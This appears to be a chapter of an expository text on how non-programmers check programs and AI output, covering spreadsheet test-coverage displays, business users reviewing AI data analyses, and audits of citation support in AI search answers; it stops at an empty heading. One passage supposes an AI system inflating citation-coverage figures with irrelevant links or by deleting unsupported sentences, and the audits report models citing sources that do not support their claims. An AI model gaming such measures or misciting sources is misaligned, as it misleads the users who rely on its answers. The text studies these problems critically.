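Few experiments of this kind have involved people who cannot program. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes APEL, a system for finding the right database query among several candidates. For the question "How old is the youngest person?", APEL builds a small database on which the candidate queries give different answers. The person sees the question, the database and the answers 19 and 23, but not the code, and picks the correct answer.

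APEL and TiCoder both look for an input on which the candidates give different results, but APEL shows those results side by side. That may avoid some of the problems with the list 1, 2, 4, 6. A person may approve a 3 shown alone, or write 3 when shown nothing, but having to choose between 0 and 3 gives them a reason to reread the words "starting from 0". Fakhoury and colleagues did not test this format. For the refund program, the question would be whether to approve or refuse an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars.

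Judging code by test cases requires examples small enough for a person to work out the answer. If two programs use 10,000 customer records to estimate how much a discount raises sales, and one gives 3.1% and the other 4.2%, a manager could only guess which to choose. For realistic data analyses, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) had business users judge plain-language explanations instead of test cases.

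## Spreadsheet users shown how much they have tested

Unlike most of the people in those experiments, spreadsheet users usually can't program, although every formula they enter is a small program that may contain a bug. In the late 1990s, Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and colleagues at Oregon State University began showing these users an adequacy measure while they worked. They called the method "What You See Is What You Test", or WYSIWYT, and built it into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet whose cells can be placed anywhere on the screen. Users needed no training in testing and did not have to know what the measure was based on.

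### From a tick to a blue border

The method works in five steps, which Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, describe in detail:

1. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which means "untested". Cells that hold only typed-in values have a thin black border, since they contain no formula to test.
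2. When users see a value that is right for the current inputs, they tick a box in the corner of its cell.
3. The system credits the data dependencies that produced the value, including those in cells further back in the calculation.
4. The borders of the credited cells turn from red through purple to blue, and a bar shows the percentage tested for the whole spreadsheet.
5. If the user changes a formula, the system marks every dependency that the change might affect as untested, and the borders lose some of their blue.

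Before the user ticks a box, it contains a question mark if ticking it would raise the score and is empty otherwise.

The score is a form of data-flow coverage. A definition is a place where a cell gets its value, and a use is a place where another formula refers to that cell. A reference in an IF condition counts as two uses, one for when the condition is true and one for when it is false. Each dependency links one definition to one use.

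*percentage tested = dependencies that led to a ticked value ÷ all dependencies*

A dependency counts as covered only after someone has approved a result that relied on it. The score therefore resembles checked coverage, except that a person's tick replaces the written assertion. The group chose data-flow coverage mainly because a large share of spreadsheet faults are references to the wrong cell.

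Suppose the shop handles refunds in a spreadsheet with three cells, and deducts 10 dollars for return postage.

| Cell | Content |
|---|---|
| Price | 110 (typed in) |
| Refund | `=Price-10` |
| Decision | `=IF(Refund<500,"approve","needs signature")` |

As before, only refunds above 500 dollars need a signature, so the comparison should be "at most 500". The spreadsheet has three dependencies. Refund's use of Price is one, and Decision's use of Refund counts as two because the condition can be true or false.

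| Ticks so far, all on Decision | Dependencies tested | Refund border | Decision border | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | Red | Red | 0% |
| "approve" at a price of 110 | 2 of 3 | Blue | Purple | 67% |
| Also "needs signature" at a price of 910 | 3 of 3 | Blue | Blue | 100% |

The first tick turns Refund blue, although the user never ticked that cell, because the approved decision depended on it. The tick leaves Decision purple because the calculation used only the true side of the IF. To turn Decision's border blue, the user has to try a larger price, which is a sensible test.

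After the second tick everything is blue, but the bug is still there. If the user now types a price of 510, the refund is exactly 500 dollars and Decision wrongly shows "needs signature". The box beside it is empty, because ticking it would not raise the score. Nothing on the display prompts the user to check the one kind of refund that the formula gets wrong.

Data-flow coverage can require more tests than branch coverage. Suppose the shop pays the postage on faulty goods, so that Refund also contains an IF and gets its value in one of two ways. Two tests, a cheap faulty item and an expensive one with no fault, take both branches of both formulas. But Decision can use either kind of refund in either of two ways, which makes four dependencies between the two cells. The two tests cover only two of them. As with other criteria, a score of 100% may be impossible.

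### Help with finding inputs

Users who want to turn a purple border blue may not know which values to type. Fisher and colleagues built a "Help Me Test" button for this. The user can select cells or arrows between cells, and the system looks for inputs that exercise at least one untested dependency in the selection. If the user selects nothing, the system searches the whole spreadsheet.

The simpler version tries random values. The more elaborate one, called Chaining, finds the first IF that sends the calculation down the wrong branch and measures how far its condition is from changing. With a price of 110, the refund is 100 dollars, so it must rise by 400 to make the condition "below 500" false. The system raises the price by 1. This narrows the gap, so it keeps raising the price in steps of 2, 4, 8 and so on. At a price of 621, the refund is 611 dollars, the condition is false, and the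 search stops.

If no small change narrows the gap, the system goes back to the cell the condition depends on and works on the IF in that cell. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, an office's order form checks for negative quantities. The search ends with an order for −11 boxes of paper clips, since only a negative number can test that check.

When the search succeeds, the spreadsheet shows the new inputs and puts question marks in the boxes worth ticking. Users can judge one of those values or ask for different inputs. If the search runs out of time, the old inputs come back. In the group's experiments, Chaining was highly effective, usually much more so than random values, although random search improved when it had a sensible range for each input.

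The button supplies inputs, but the user still has to decide whether the results are right. It also doesn't look for boundary values. In the shop's spreadsheet, the search jumps from a refund of 355 dollars to one of 611, and would find the bug only if a step happened to land on exactly 500. Unlike TiCoder and APEL, Help Me Test has only one program, and it accepts any input that makes the condition false.

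*End-User Software Engineering*, an Oregon State University group's list of its studies, includes a trial in which 12 people had to modify a spreadsheet, six of them with the button. Those six did much better. They first tested as much as they could with their own values, then used the button often once that became difficult.

### Better testing, but not always better spreadsheets

Karen Rothermel led an experiment on the coloured borders in autumn 1999, published in 2000. People who used the method tested significantly more effectively and efficiently, without being taught the testing theory behind it. They were also significantly less overconfident, which the researchers thought might partly explain why they tested better. This is good evidence that people without training can act on a coverage display.

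According to Fisher and colleagues, the group's experiments show that users test "more adequately" and more efficiently with the method, and that it can help them detect faults. Adequacy here means the share of dependencies tested. People who can see that share can raise it more easily, so a higher score is weaker evidence for the method than a larger number of faults found.

The earlier experiments all used an unfamiliar research prototype, and none required people to create a spreadsheet. *An empirical evaluation of a testing and debugging methodology for Excel* (2006) instead had people create spreadsheets in Excel. The methodology significantly reduced the effort this took, and people rated its help very positively, but it did not affect whether the spreadsheets were correct.

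Less work for the same quality is a real benefit, but the very positive ratings are a reason for caution. A company that judged the display by asking its users would probably conclude that it prevents errors. The experiment may also have missed a modest improvement in correctness, and its participants built their own spreadsheets rather than checking finished ones.

The clearest improvement in fixing bugs came from adding assertions to the WYSIWYT colours. The assertions were limits on the values a cell may take. A grade, for example, must lie between 0 and 100, and the system circles any value outside the limits in red. In a 2002 experiment on the university's list, everyone had the WYSIWYT display, and one group also had assertions. That group was significantly better at fixing the planted bugs. Computer scientists had written the assertions in advance, so the result is stronger evidence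 that a good oracle helps than that users can supply one. In a follow-up later that year, users did enter their own assertions, after the system had made them curious by guessing limits that were usually blatantly wrong.

### Ticks on wrong values

The percentage tested rises with every useful tick, whether or not the ticked value is right. In the thesis *Garbage in, garbage out*, Phalgune calls user errors such as ticking a wrong value "oracle mistakes". Two experiments by the Oregon State group measured how often users made them. In both, participants could also place an X on a wrong value, and the system then shaded the cells that might have caused it, using darker red for more likely causes.

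Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues (2003), in *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization*, asked ten business students to think aloud while they tested and corrected two spreadsheets, one for course grades and one for a payroll. Each spreadsheet contained five planted faults. All ten students had the coloured borders, and five also had the shading. Those five placed 241 ticks, 11 of them (4.6%) on wrong values, and never put an X on a right value.

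The students' remarks suggest why the mistakes went in one direction. The recordings contain ten statements indicating that students ticked values when they were unsure. One student ticked an insurance premium because "I think that one's right for now". The same student considered placing an X elsewhere but was unsure and left the question mark in place. Prabhakararao and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to contradict a computer's calculation. If so, people tick when in doubt, which raises the score. A separate mark for "probably right" would at least keep guesses out of the percentage.

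*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel, 2005) used similar spreadsheets with 20 students who had no programming experience. The planted faults were mistakes that other spreadsheet users had made.

| Spreadsheet | Time limit | Ticks on wrong values | Xs on right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 20 minutes | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Payroll | 30 minutes | 20.6% | 3.3% |

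The payroll spreadsheet was larger, its cells depended on each other in more complicated ways, and its faults were harder to spot. People most need a reliable display for spreadsheets like this. The paper's discussion gives the share of mistaken tests as just under 25%, which is impossible if neither ticks nor Xs were wrong more than 20.6% of the time. The figure may come from adding the two payroll percentages, although they are shares of different totals.

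Suppose a user needs ten ticks to turn a spreadsheet as faulty as the payroll completely blue. If each tick independently has a 20.6% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 10% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster, because one wrong formula can produce several wrong values, so the true figure may well be higher. Even so, in many completely blue spreadsheets of this kind, some of the blue would come from ticks on wrong values.

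The percentages are also weak evidence of how well people notice errors. If 5% of a spreadsheet's values are wrong and a user ticks every value without looking, only 5% of the ticks are wrong, even though the user has noticed no errors. A reviewer would need to know what share of the wrong values people approved, which neither paper reports.

When a user wrongly ticks a value, the system counts every dependency behind it as tested, so cells further back in the calculation also turn bluer, including the one with the fault. The two experiments measured how wrong ticks affected the shading, which relies on the same ticks, but not how much of the blue came from wrong ticks. In the 2005 experiment, 74% of debugging sessions included at least one wrong tick or X.

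In the earlier experiment, four wrong ticks misled three of the five students who had the shading. One of them had ticked the weighted midterm grade, whose formula was faulty. Later he noticed that the total score was wrong and marked it with an X. Because of his earlier tick, the midterm cell had the same pale shade as its correct neighbours instead of being one of the two darkest in the spreadsheet. He needed more than six minutes to find the fault. Another student in a similar position did nothing for almost seven minutes.

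The effect on a finished spreadsheet could be worse, because someone who sees only blue borders has no warning that a value is wrong. These students had found another wrong value, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

### Confidence in spreadsheets that contain errors

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews decades of research on how often people get spreadsheets wrong. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people working alone made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. That rate is low for a single cell, but a final figure may depend on many cells. If errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 25 cells is wrong, and about a 98% chance for 100 cells.

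Inspections of spreadsheets in actual use found similar results. Panko combines several sets of inspections, most by commercial auditing firms, which found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. The firms may have inspected unusually important or suspect spreadsheets, and not every error changes a decision, so the figure does not mean that 94% of all spreadsheets give harmful results.

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found only 60% of the errors on average. In one of the studies Panko cites, experienced users worked faster than others but didn't find more errors.

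Spreadsheet developers are nevertheless highly confident. Panko attributes this to people remembering the errors they have corrected but having no comparable experience of the errors that remain. By this account, someone who finds three mistakes in an hour of testing can become more confident in a spreadsheet that still contains two others.

*Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* measured this confidence by asking people to estimate the probability that they had made an error, then comparing the average estimate with the share of spreadsheets that were wrong. The comparison confirmed that people were strongly overconfident. In the second experiment, some participants first learned what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same task. The warning reduced their overconfidence and, somewhat, their errors, but not enough to make the spreadsheets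 safe.

That result may help explain why the coloured borders reduced overconfidence in the 1999 experiment. Red borders are also a warning, and a more specific one, because they show which formulas nobody has checked. A completely blue screen gives no warning, and it appears after users have ticked many values and probably corrected a few, when, by Panko's account, they are likely to feel surest. The experiments do not show how confident users were at that stage if their spreadsheets still had errors.

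Like other coverage measures, the display also cannot detect omissions, which are one of the most common kinds of mistake. Omissions made up 31% of the errors in one of Panko's experiments and 53% in another, where the wording of the task encouraged them. If the shop forgot to deduct the postage, the Refund formula would be `=Price`, and a single dependency would still link Refund to Price.

### How people test their own spreadsheets

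In *Spreadsheet Testing in Practice*, Roy, Hermans and Van Deursen (2017) interviewed 12 people in nine countries who use spreadsheets at work, and then surveyed 72 people. Ten of the 12 described some form of testing, and a large share of those surveyed said they test too. They test mostly by hand and without a fixed method. None of the 12 used a testing tool or knew that such tools existed, nearly two decades after the Oregon State group first published its method.

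Roy and colleagues' sample probably makes users look more careful than they are. The researchers approached some people because they were known experts, and recruited others through newsletters, Twitter and online courses about spreadsheets. Even in this group, one data analyst said she had no idea how one could test a spreadsheet.

Two of the informal habits they described provide an oracle that doesn't rely on somebody glancing at a number and finding it plausible. Seven interviewees write extra formulas to check a rule that must always hold, such as total credits and total debits cancelling out. Six calculate the same result in two ways and compare the answers. A coverage display leaves the user to judge whether a value is right, and the ticks on the payroll suggest that users often get this wrong. Neither habit shows which formulas a user has never tried with a different input, so the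 display and the check formulas would complement each other.

Existing software could not adopt the original display unchanged, because the Forms/3 experiments used ordinary formulas without macros and commercial programs have many more features. Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling a Dataflow Testing Methodology to the Multiparadigm World of Commercial Spreadsheets* that the group had until then studied the method with only a limited set of spreadsheet features.

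### When somebody else wrote the formulas

WYSIWYT assumes that people test a spreadsheet bit by bit as they build it. Someone who has just written the Refund formula knows that it should deduct 10 dollars, so they can judge whether to tick the result. If an AI system delivers the whole spreadsheet at once, the user has to work out what each cell is for before judging its value. They may recognise a wrong final figure but not a wrong intermediate one.

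The experiments on wrong ticks predate AI-written formulas, but the students in them, like users checking AI-written formulas, tested formulas they had not written. They worked from a description of what the spreadsheet should do and, in the think-aloud study, one or two examples of correct results. Their error rates are therefore more relevant to checking AI-written formulas than the results from people who built their own spreadsheets. An office user may do worse, since the students knew they were looking for errors and someone who has asked an AI system for a working spreadsheet may not expect any. But an office user often knows the business far better than a student knows an invented payroll.

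Crediting the cells that feed into a ticked cell is also riskier when the user didn't write the formulas. When someone who wrote the spreadsheet ticks Decision, the credit to Refund reflects some knowledge of how the two fit together. A user who wrote neither formula may tick "approve" only because a small refund should be approved. That tick still turns Refund blue, even if its formula adds the postage instead of subtracting it. The error doesn't show in Decision, because refunds of 100 and 120 dollars are both approved.

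An AI system could also place the ticks itself, but those ticks might share the formulas' mistakes, as can tests it writes for its own code. A display could therefore count only ticks from people and show the input, the result and who approved it. In the shop's spreadsheet, the manager would see approved refunds of 100 and 900 dollars and could ask about a refund of 500.

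## Business users checking AI data analyses

When a manager asks an AI system to analyse sales figures, the system often writes a program, runs it and returns a few paragraphs about its method and results. The manager may not get even a spreadsheet to test. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), Yuvraj Virk and Dongyu Liu of the University of California, Davis, tested whether marketing and sales staff can find the flaws in such paragraphs. In the study, 18 of 26 professionals reported using tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

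### Eight analyses, each with a warning

Virk and Liu recruited ten people online. All had a degree, worked in marketing, sales or business development, and used marketing data for decisions at least once a month. None had worked in programming or data science. They judged eight analyses of the same table, which held 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for an invented TV company.

For each task, the language model Llama-3.1-70B revised its code until the code ran without an error, then described its method and results. The reviewers saw only this description, which Virk and Liu had checked against the code, corrected where necessary and put into accessible language. The study did not cover mistakes visible only in the code, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Researchers don't correct the explanations that a commercial tool gives its users, so in this respect the reviewers'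 job was easier than it would be at work.

The researchers also tried hard to make the reviewers suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI's methods or results often had mistakes, some hard to notice. The reviewers had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. Each earned $8, and the top three earned another $6.

### What the reviewers missed

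The reviewers did not consistently find any of the flaws. Many flaws were each noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad decision.

The reviewers' lack of technical training only partly explains this. They reported 79 flaws, and Virk and Liu classify 72.2% as technical, 33.3% as related to marketing and 40.7% as detectable without knowledge of either field, with some flaws in more than one group. (The percentages can't be shares of 79, but they all fit a total of 54, which may be the number of different flaws.) People with no background in data science therefore raised valid technical objections. They also missed problems in their own field. For example, most of the marketing and sales staff did not object when the AI left holidays out of its explanation of why sales peaked on certain dates.

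In another task, the AI compared two ways of predicting sales and chose the one with the lower mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. It reported an error of about 133,936,095. The square root, roughly 11,600, is a typical error in the units of the sales figures, but even that means little unless the reader knows what normal sales are. A marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method. A chief marketing officer raised a sound objection that requires no knowledge of statistics: "we're just supposed to trust the results".

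Reviewers noticed errors in what the AI said it had done more often than they noticed omissions. When the task was to add variables that would help predict sales, no reviewer named one that the AI should have added, such as a variable for the delayed effect of advertising. Readers can check a stated step against what they know, but they have to think of a missing step themselves.

When the AI looked for the best level of advertising and other spending, it considered only levels the company had tried before, and all ten reviewers accepted this too. Virk and Liu count it as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. An analyst could defend the AI's choice, since the task called for "reasonable ranges" and a model fitted to past spending is least reliable outside that range. The counts of missed flaws therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

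The reviewers had read the warning eight times, so ignorance of AI's weaknesses cannot explain the results. Most people know without a warning that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI does so at least sometimes. Of those who were asked about checking and answered, about three quarters said they check its output at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings and responded better to advice to check the results.

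### One price out of a range

In the task most relevant to coverage, the AI had to calculate how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars. It calculated the result only for 1,000 dollars, and five of the ten reviewers noticed this.

This can be read as a coverage failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the model predicts sales will rise by 12% at a price of $800, 15% at $900 and 9% at $1,000, and fall at any higher price. The right answer is then at least 15%, but the AI reports 9% because its program tried only $1,000. Statement coverage could still be 100%, because a program can run every line while testing a single price. The program did not cover the rest of the price range the user asked about.

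A display could show the gap in two lines:

- Range requested: 800 to 1,200 dollars
- Prices tried: 1,000 dollars

A sales manager could understand this without knowing how the model works. A list of the prices tried would be better than a percentage, because the percentage would depend on the step size. One price is 20% of the range in steps of 100 dollars but 0.25% in steps of one dollar. The display would also have to use the range from the user's request. If it used the range from the AI's program, it would show that the program had tried one price out of one.

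Virk and Liu did not test such a display, but it would plausibly help, because spreadsheet users without training tested more thoroughly when coloured borders showed them what they had not yet tested. However, the display would not show whether the predictions are right. If the company never charged 900 dollars in those 27 weeks, the predicted 15% may be little more than a guess. The display also would not have revealed the missing holidays.

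### Separate steps and listed alternatives

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tested two explanations for the missed flaws. Readers might overlook the AI's decisions because they are buried in paragraphs, or accept them because they can't think of an alternative. They split each description into separate steps, and in one of two versions they also listed two alternatives for each step. Another 18 people each judged four tasks in each version, so nine people saw each version of each task.

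| Description of the pricing analysis | Noticed the single price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

This was the only flaw that people found substantially more often because of the separate steps alone. The numbers are too small to rule out chance. An exact test gives p = 0.14 for the difference between paragraphs and steps, and p = 0.13 for the difference between steps with and without alternatives. The second survey also used new AI-generated answers, so people in the two surveys judged different text.

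The alternatives had mixed effects on the other tasks. People who saw them found fewer flaws in three of the eight tasks, including the pricing task, where the alternatives were technical and the flaws fairly simple. In the task with the uninterpretable error figure, one alternative was the percentage of the variation in sales that a model explains, which would have solved the problem. But Virk and Liu report that alternatives often made little difference even when they pointed directly to a flaw.

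In four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, although the flaws had no direct connection to the alternatives. The researchers suggest that seeing alternatives may make people think harder in general, and they call this early evidence. In three of those tasks, the example flaw they list is an omission, such as the missing holidays. Alternatives may therefore help readers think about what an analysis leaves out, but the study is too small to confirm this.

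Some people recognised a better alternative when they saw one and others did not. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference, so a company can't assume that its most senior marketer is its best reviewer.

Every analysis in the study had at least one flaw, so the results don't show how often people would reject a good one. Llama-3.1-70B was released in 2024, and a current model might well have tried the whole price range. That would reduce the number of flaws without making people better at noticing those that remained. The reviewers might also have done better with their own company's data.

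There is less evidence from other tools. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), an AI system that helps people build spreadsheets, participants did little testing, and evaluators later found formula errors in the results. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who query databases in plain language, does not establish whether they notice when a query runs but returns the wrong result. It recommends planting such errors and measuring how often people catch them.

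### How trained analysts check

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts at a large software company check data analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Unlike the marketing staff, the analysts could see the code and the data, including the tables that each step produced, as well as the explanation. Each analyst checked between one and four of the ten analyses, making 52 checks in all. Eight of the ten analyses contained errors.

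In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts began with what the AI had done and used the data mainly to follow its steps. They turned to the data in 17 of the 31 cases where they suspected a problem. For example, one analysis was supposed to list the five top-rated Nivea products. An analyst noticed that the AI had not considered the brand "Nivea Men", then filtered the original table and checked individual products to see what was missing.

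Gu and colleagues do not report how often the analysts reached the right verdict, but their appendix lists the stages of every check. A count from that list shows that analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of faulty analyses and in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones. In some of those 28 checks, the analyst may have noticed something other than the real error. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance.

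One task shows that programming skill does not guarantee that a user will catch an AI's mistake. The AI was asked to find the city with the most incoming flights and count each airline's flights there, but it counted booking rows instead of flights. A strategist who mainly uses spreadsheets thought 2,800 flights sounded like a lot for one day and began to question the method. A software engineer with 15 years of experience was sceptical at first, but after comparing the AI's explanation and code with the data, decided that the result "looked more or less correct".

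Another analyst had to check how many different products customers had bought in November and returned. The AI had counted units, so three returned copies of the same product counted as three. The analyst looked through the original data and used the AI's explanation and code to work out the expected answer, got the same wrong number, and accepted the result. This is the same mistake as taking a test's expected result from the faulty program.

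Analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In an analysis of hotel rankings, the AI stated the assumption that a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column only held a yes-or-no value for each hotel, and two analysts noticed the misreading. Gu and colleagues did not vary these statements systematically, but the observation fits the marketing study, where people were better at spotting stated errors than omissions.

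### When looking at the result is enough

Scientists who program also check AI-written code informally, and most do it alone. O'Brien and colleagues collected accounts from such scientists in summer 2025, of which 506 were usable. Besides running the code, the most common check was inspecting its output, which 22.5% of the accounts mentioned. Reading the code came up in 19.4% and looking at a chart in 16.2%. Only 7.5% described comparing the output with a known result, and 2% asking another person to review it. The choice of checks hardly varied with programming experience. Most respondents worked at American universities, and they may have made checks they didn't mention.

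O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about judging results by eye. Some found that it catches errors, while others found that it makes people overconfident in wrong results. The cases above suggest that judging by eye works when the viewer's expectation comes from somewhere other than the AI. One of Gu's analysts knew that "Jurassic World" is not a Bollywood film, and another knew that a set of percentages should add up to 100. The analyst who accepted the count of returned products also had a clear expectation, but it came partly from the AI.

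*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites research in which people gave wrong AI estimates more weight when the estimates agreed with their own initial errors. The paper suggests that checking an analysis may require going back to the original source, which for these biologists is the tissue images.

Users can easily be overconfident when checking charts. One scientist in O'Brien's survey called a chart "literally visually validated", and respondents who had used AI for charts were more confident in their ability to evaluate the output than those who had used it for other tasks (4.32 against 4.07 out of 5). Looking at a chart is the right way to check a change of colour, but a chart of monthly refunds can look correct even if the program dropped every refund of exactly 500 dollars before drawing it. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming,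 Together at Last?* (2026) questions the common belief that non-experts can judge a program by its visual output alone. Its participants found it harder to tell whether the AI had done what they asked when it returned a lot of code, and they largely ignored the plain-language summaries that GitHub Copilot added.

O'Brien and colleagues think it matters more that a check brings in independent evidence than that it is formal. One scientist made two small data files whose right answers were easy to work out, and ran the AI's code on them. A sales manager could do the same without reading any code, by inventing a few weeks of sales in which 900 dollars is obviously the best price and having the AI run the same program on them. The manager would then see that a program that tries only 1,000 dollars gets the answer wrong.

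## Citation coverage in AI-written answers

AI systems can answer many questions in prose, without code or tables of figures. If the shop's manager asks what the law says about refunds, an AI search tool writes a page with a small numbered link after most sentences. Prose has no branches to run, so the nearest equivalent to code coverage is the share of claims that the answer ties to evidence. It is easy to see which sentences have a link, but checking whether the linked pages support them takes more work.

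### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures:

*citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need support*

*citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations*

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" counts every sentence as needing support, except questions to the user and remarks about the AI system itself. Even "The Pope is Catholic" needs support, because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be news to another.

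Suppose the manager's answer has ten sentences about refund law. Eight of them carry one citation each, and six of those citations hold.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a citation | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Citation recall | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Citation precision | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The manager sees only the 80% figure. One of the two bad citations might link to a government page about the 14-day return period for online purchases, while the sentence citing it applies that period to all purchases. The page is real and on the right subject, so a quick look would not reveal the error.

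An AI system can improve any of these figures without finding better evidence. Adding irrelevant links to the last two sentences raises the share of cited sentences to 100%, leaves recall at 60% and lowers precision to 60%. Removing the two bad links instead raises precision to 100%. Deleting all four unsupported sentences raises every figure to 100%, even if one of them contained the only mention of a rule that the shop must follow.

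When several citations together support a sentence, they can count towards precision even if none supports the whole sentence alone. Liu, Zhang and Liang give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Both sources count because each supports part of the sentence and together they support all of it.

### Who decides whether a source supports a claim

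In the 2023 study, 34 trained annotators read the answers and the cited pages. They counted a sentence as supported if one could fairly put "according to these pages" in front of it. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, but the cited NASA page said only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. When three people judged the same answers, any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time.

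A person takes about four minutes to judge each answer with citations, so later audits use a language model as the judge. SourceCheckup is a system that does this for medical answers. According to the prompts in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early paper on the system, a model splits each answer into separate medical facts and drops remarks about the answer's limitations. A model then marks each fact as found or not found in the source.

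Citation coverage scores depend on how finely an answer is divided for checking. If a sentence contains three facts and its source supports two, the sentence scores 0% under sentence-level recall but 67% if each fact is counted separately. Results from audits that split answers differently are therefore hard to compare.

The judge also makes mistakes. In the SourceCheckup preprint, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports was higher than the rate at which the doctors agreed with each other. That is good enough for many purposes, but less so for measuring a very reliable system. Suppose a judge is wrong about 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. If sources support 95% of an answer's claims, the judge will report only about 84%, because it wrongly rejects 11.4% of all the claims and wrongly accepts 0.6%.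 If the true figure is 50%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the judge reports the correct figure.

Measuring citation coverage also requires deciding which sentences each citation covers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. AI systems often cite this way, but if a link is meant to cover only the last sentence, the earlier ones count as errors. The researchers, at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, also warn that a model used as a judge may favour text that resembles its own.

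The cost of judging is falling. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes small models, built only for judging, that match large judges at a fraction of the cost. A search tool could run one on every answer before showing it.

### Audits from 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang asked four search tools 1,450 questions each. The questions included old Google searches, requests for simple explanations on Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision). Perplexity had the highest recall (68.7%) and YouChat the lowest (11.1%), while Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%).

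Annotators also rated how useful the answers seemed, and the order was reversed, with YouChat first and Bing Chat last. Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which almost guarantees that a citation is accurate. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was mostly irrelevant.

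In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

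Those last two figures suggest the errors cluster in certain answers. If every statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, only 34% of three-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of the answers were. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has some reason to suspect the others.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public tools on 303 questions in August 2025. Some were ordinary AI search engines, and others were "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by its listed sources, compared with 53.6% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

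The exact percentages are doubtful. The model that judged support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgements on a sample of 100. Gemini's citation accuracy, the study's term for precision, is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the table, its reports average about six citations, three or four of them accurate, but they contain hardly any relevant statements that are supported. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. The wide spread between tools is a safer finding than any one tool's score.

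In 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They used three increasingly difficult checks, which tested whether a cited link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
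| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is close to citation precision because it excludes claims without any citation. A reader who checks only that a link opens and glances at the headline will nearly always find no problem. But for three of the four models in the table, the facts fail the third check more than half the time. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

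When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) from 2 to 150, the share of claims with supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. Longer reports may also have more uncited sentences before each citation, which the researchers' rule would then assign to that citation. The starting percentages may also be based on few claims (11 out of 14 would give 78.6%, for example), but a long list of sources is still a poor reason to trust a report.

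### How citations affect trust

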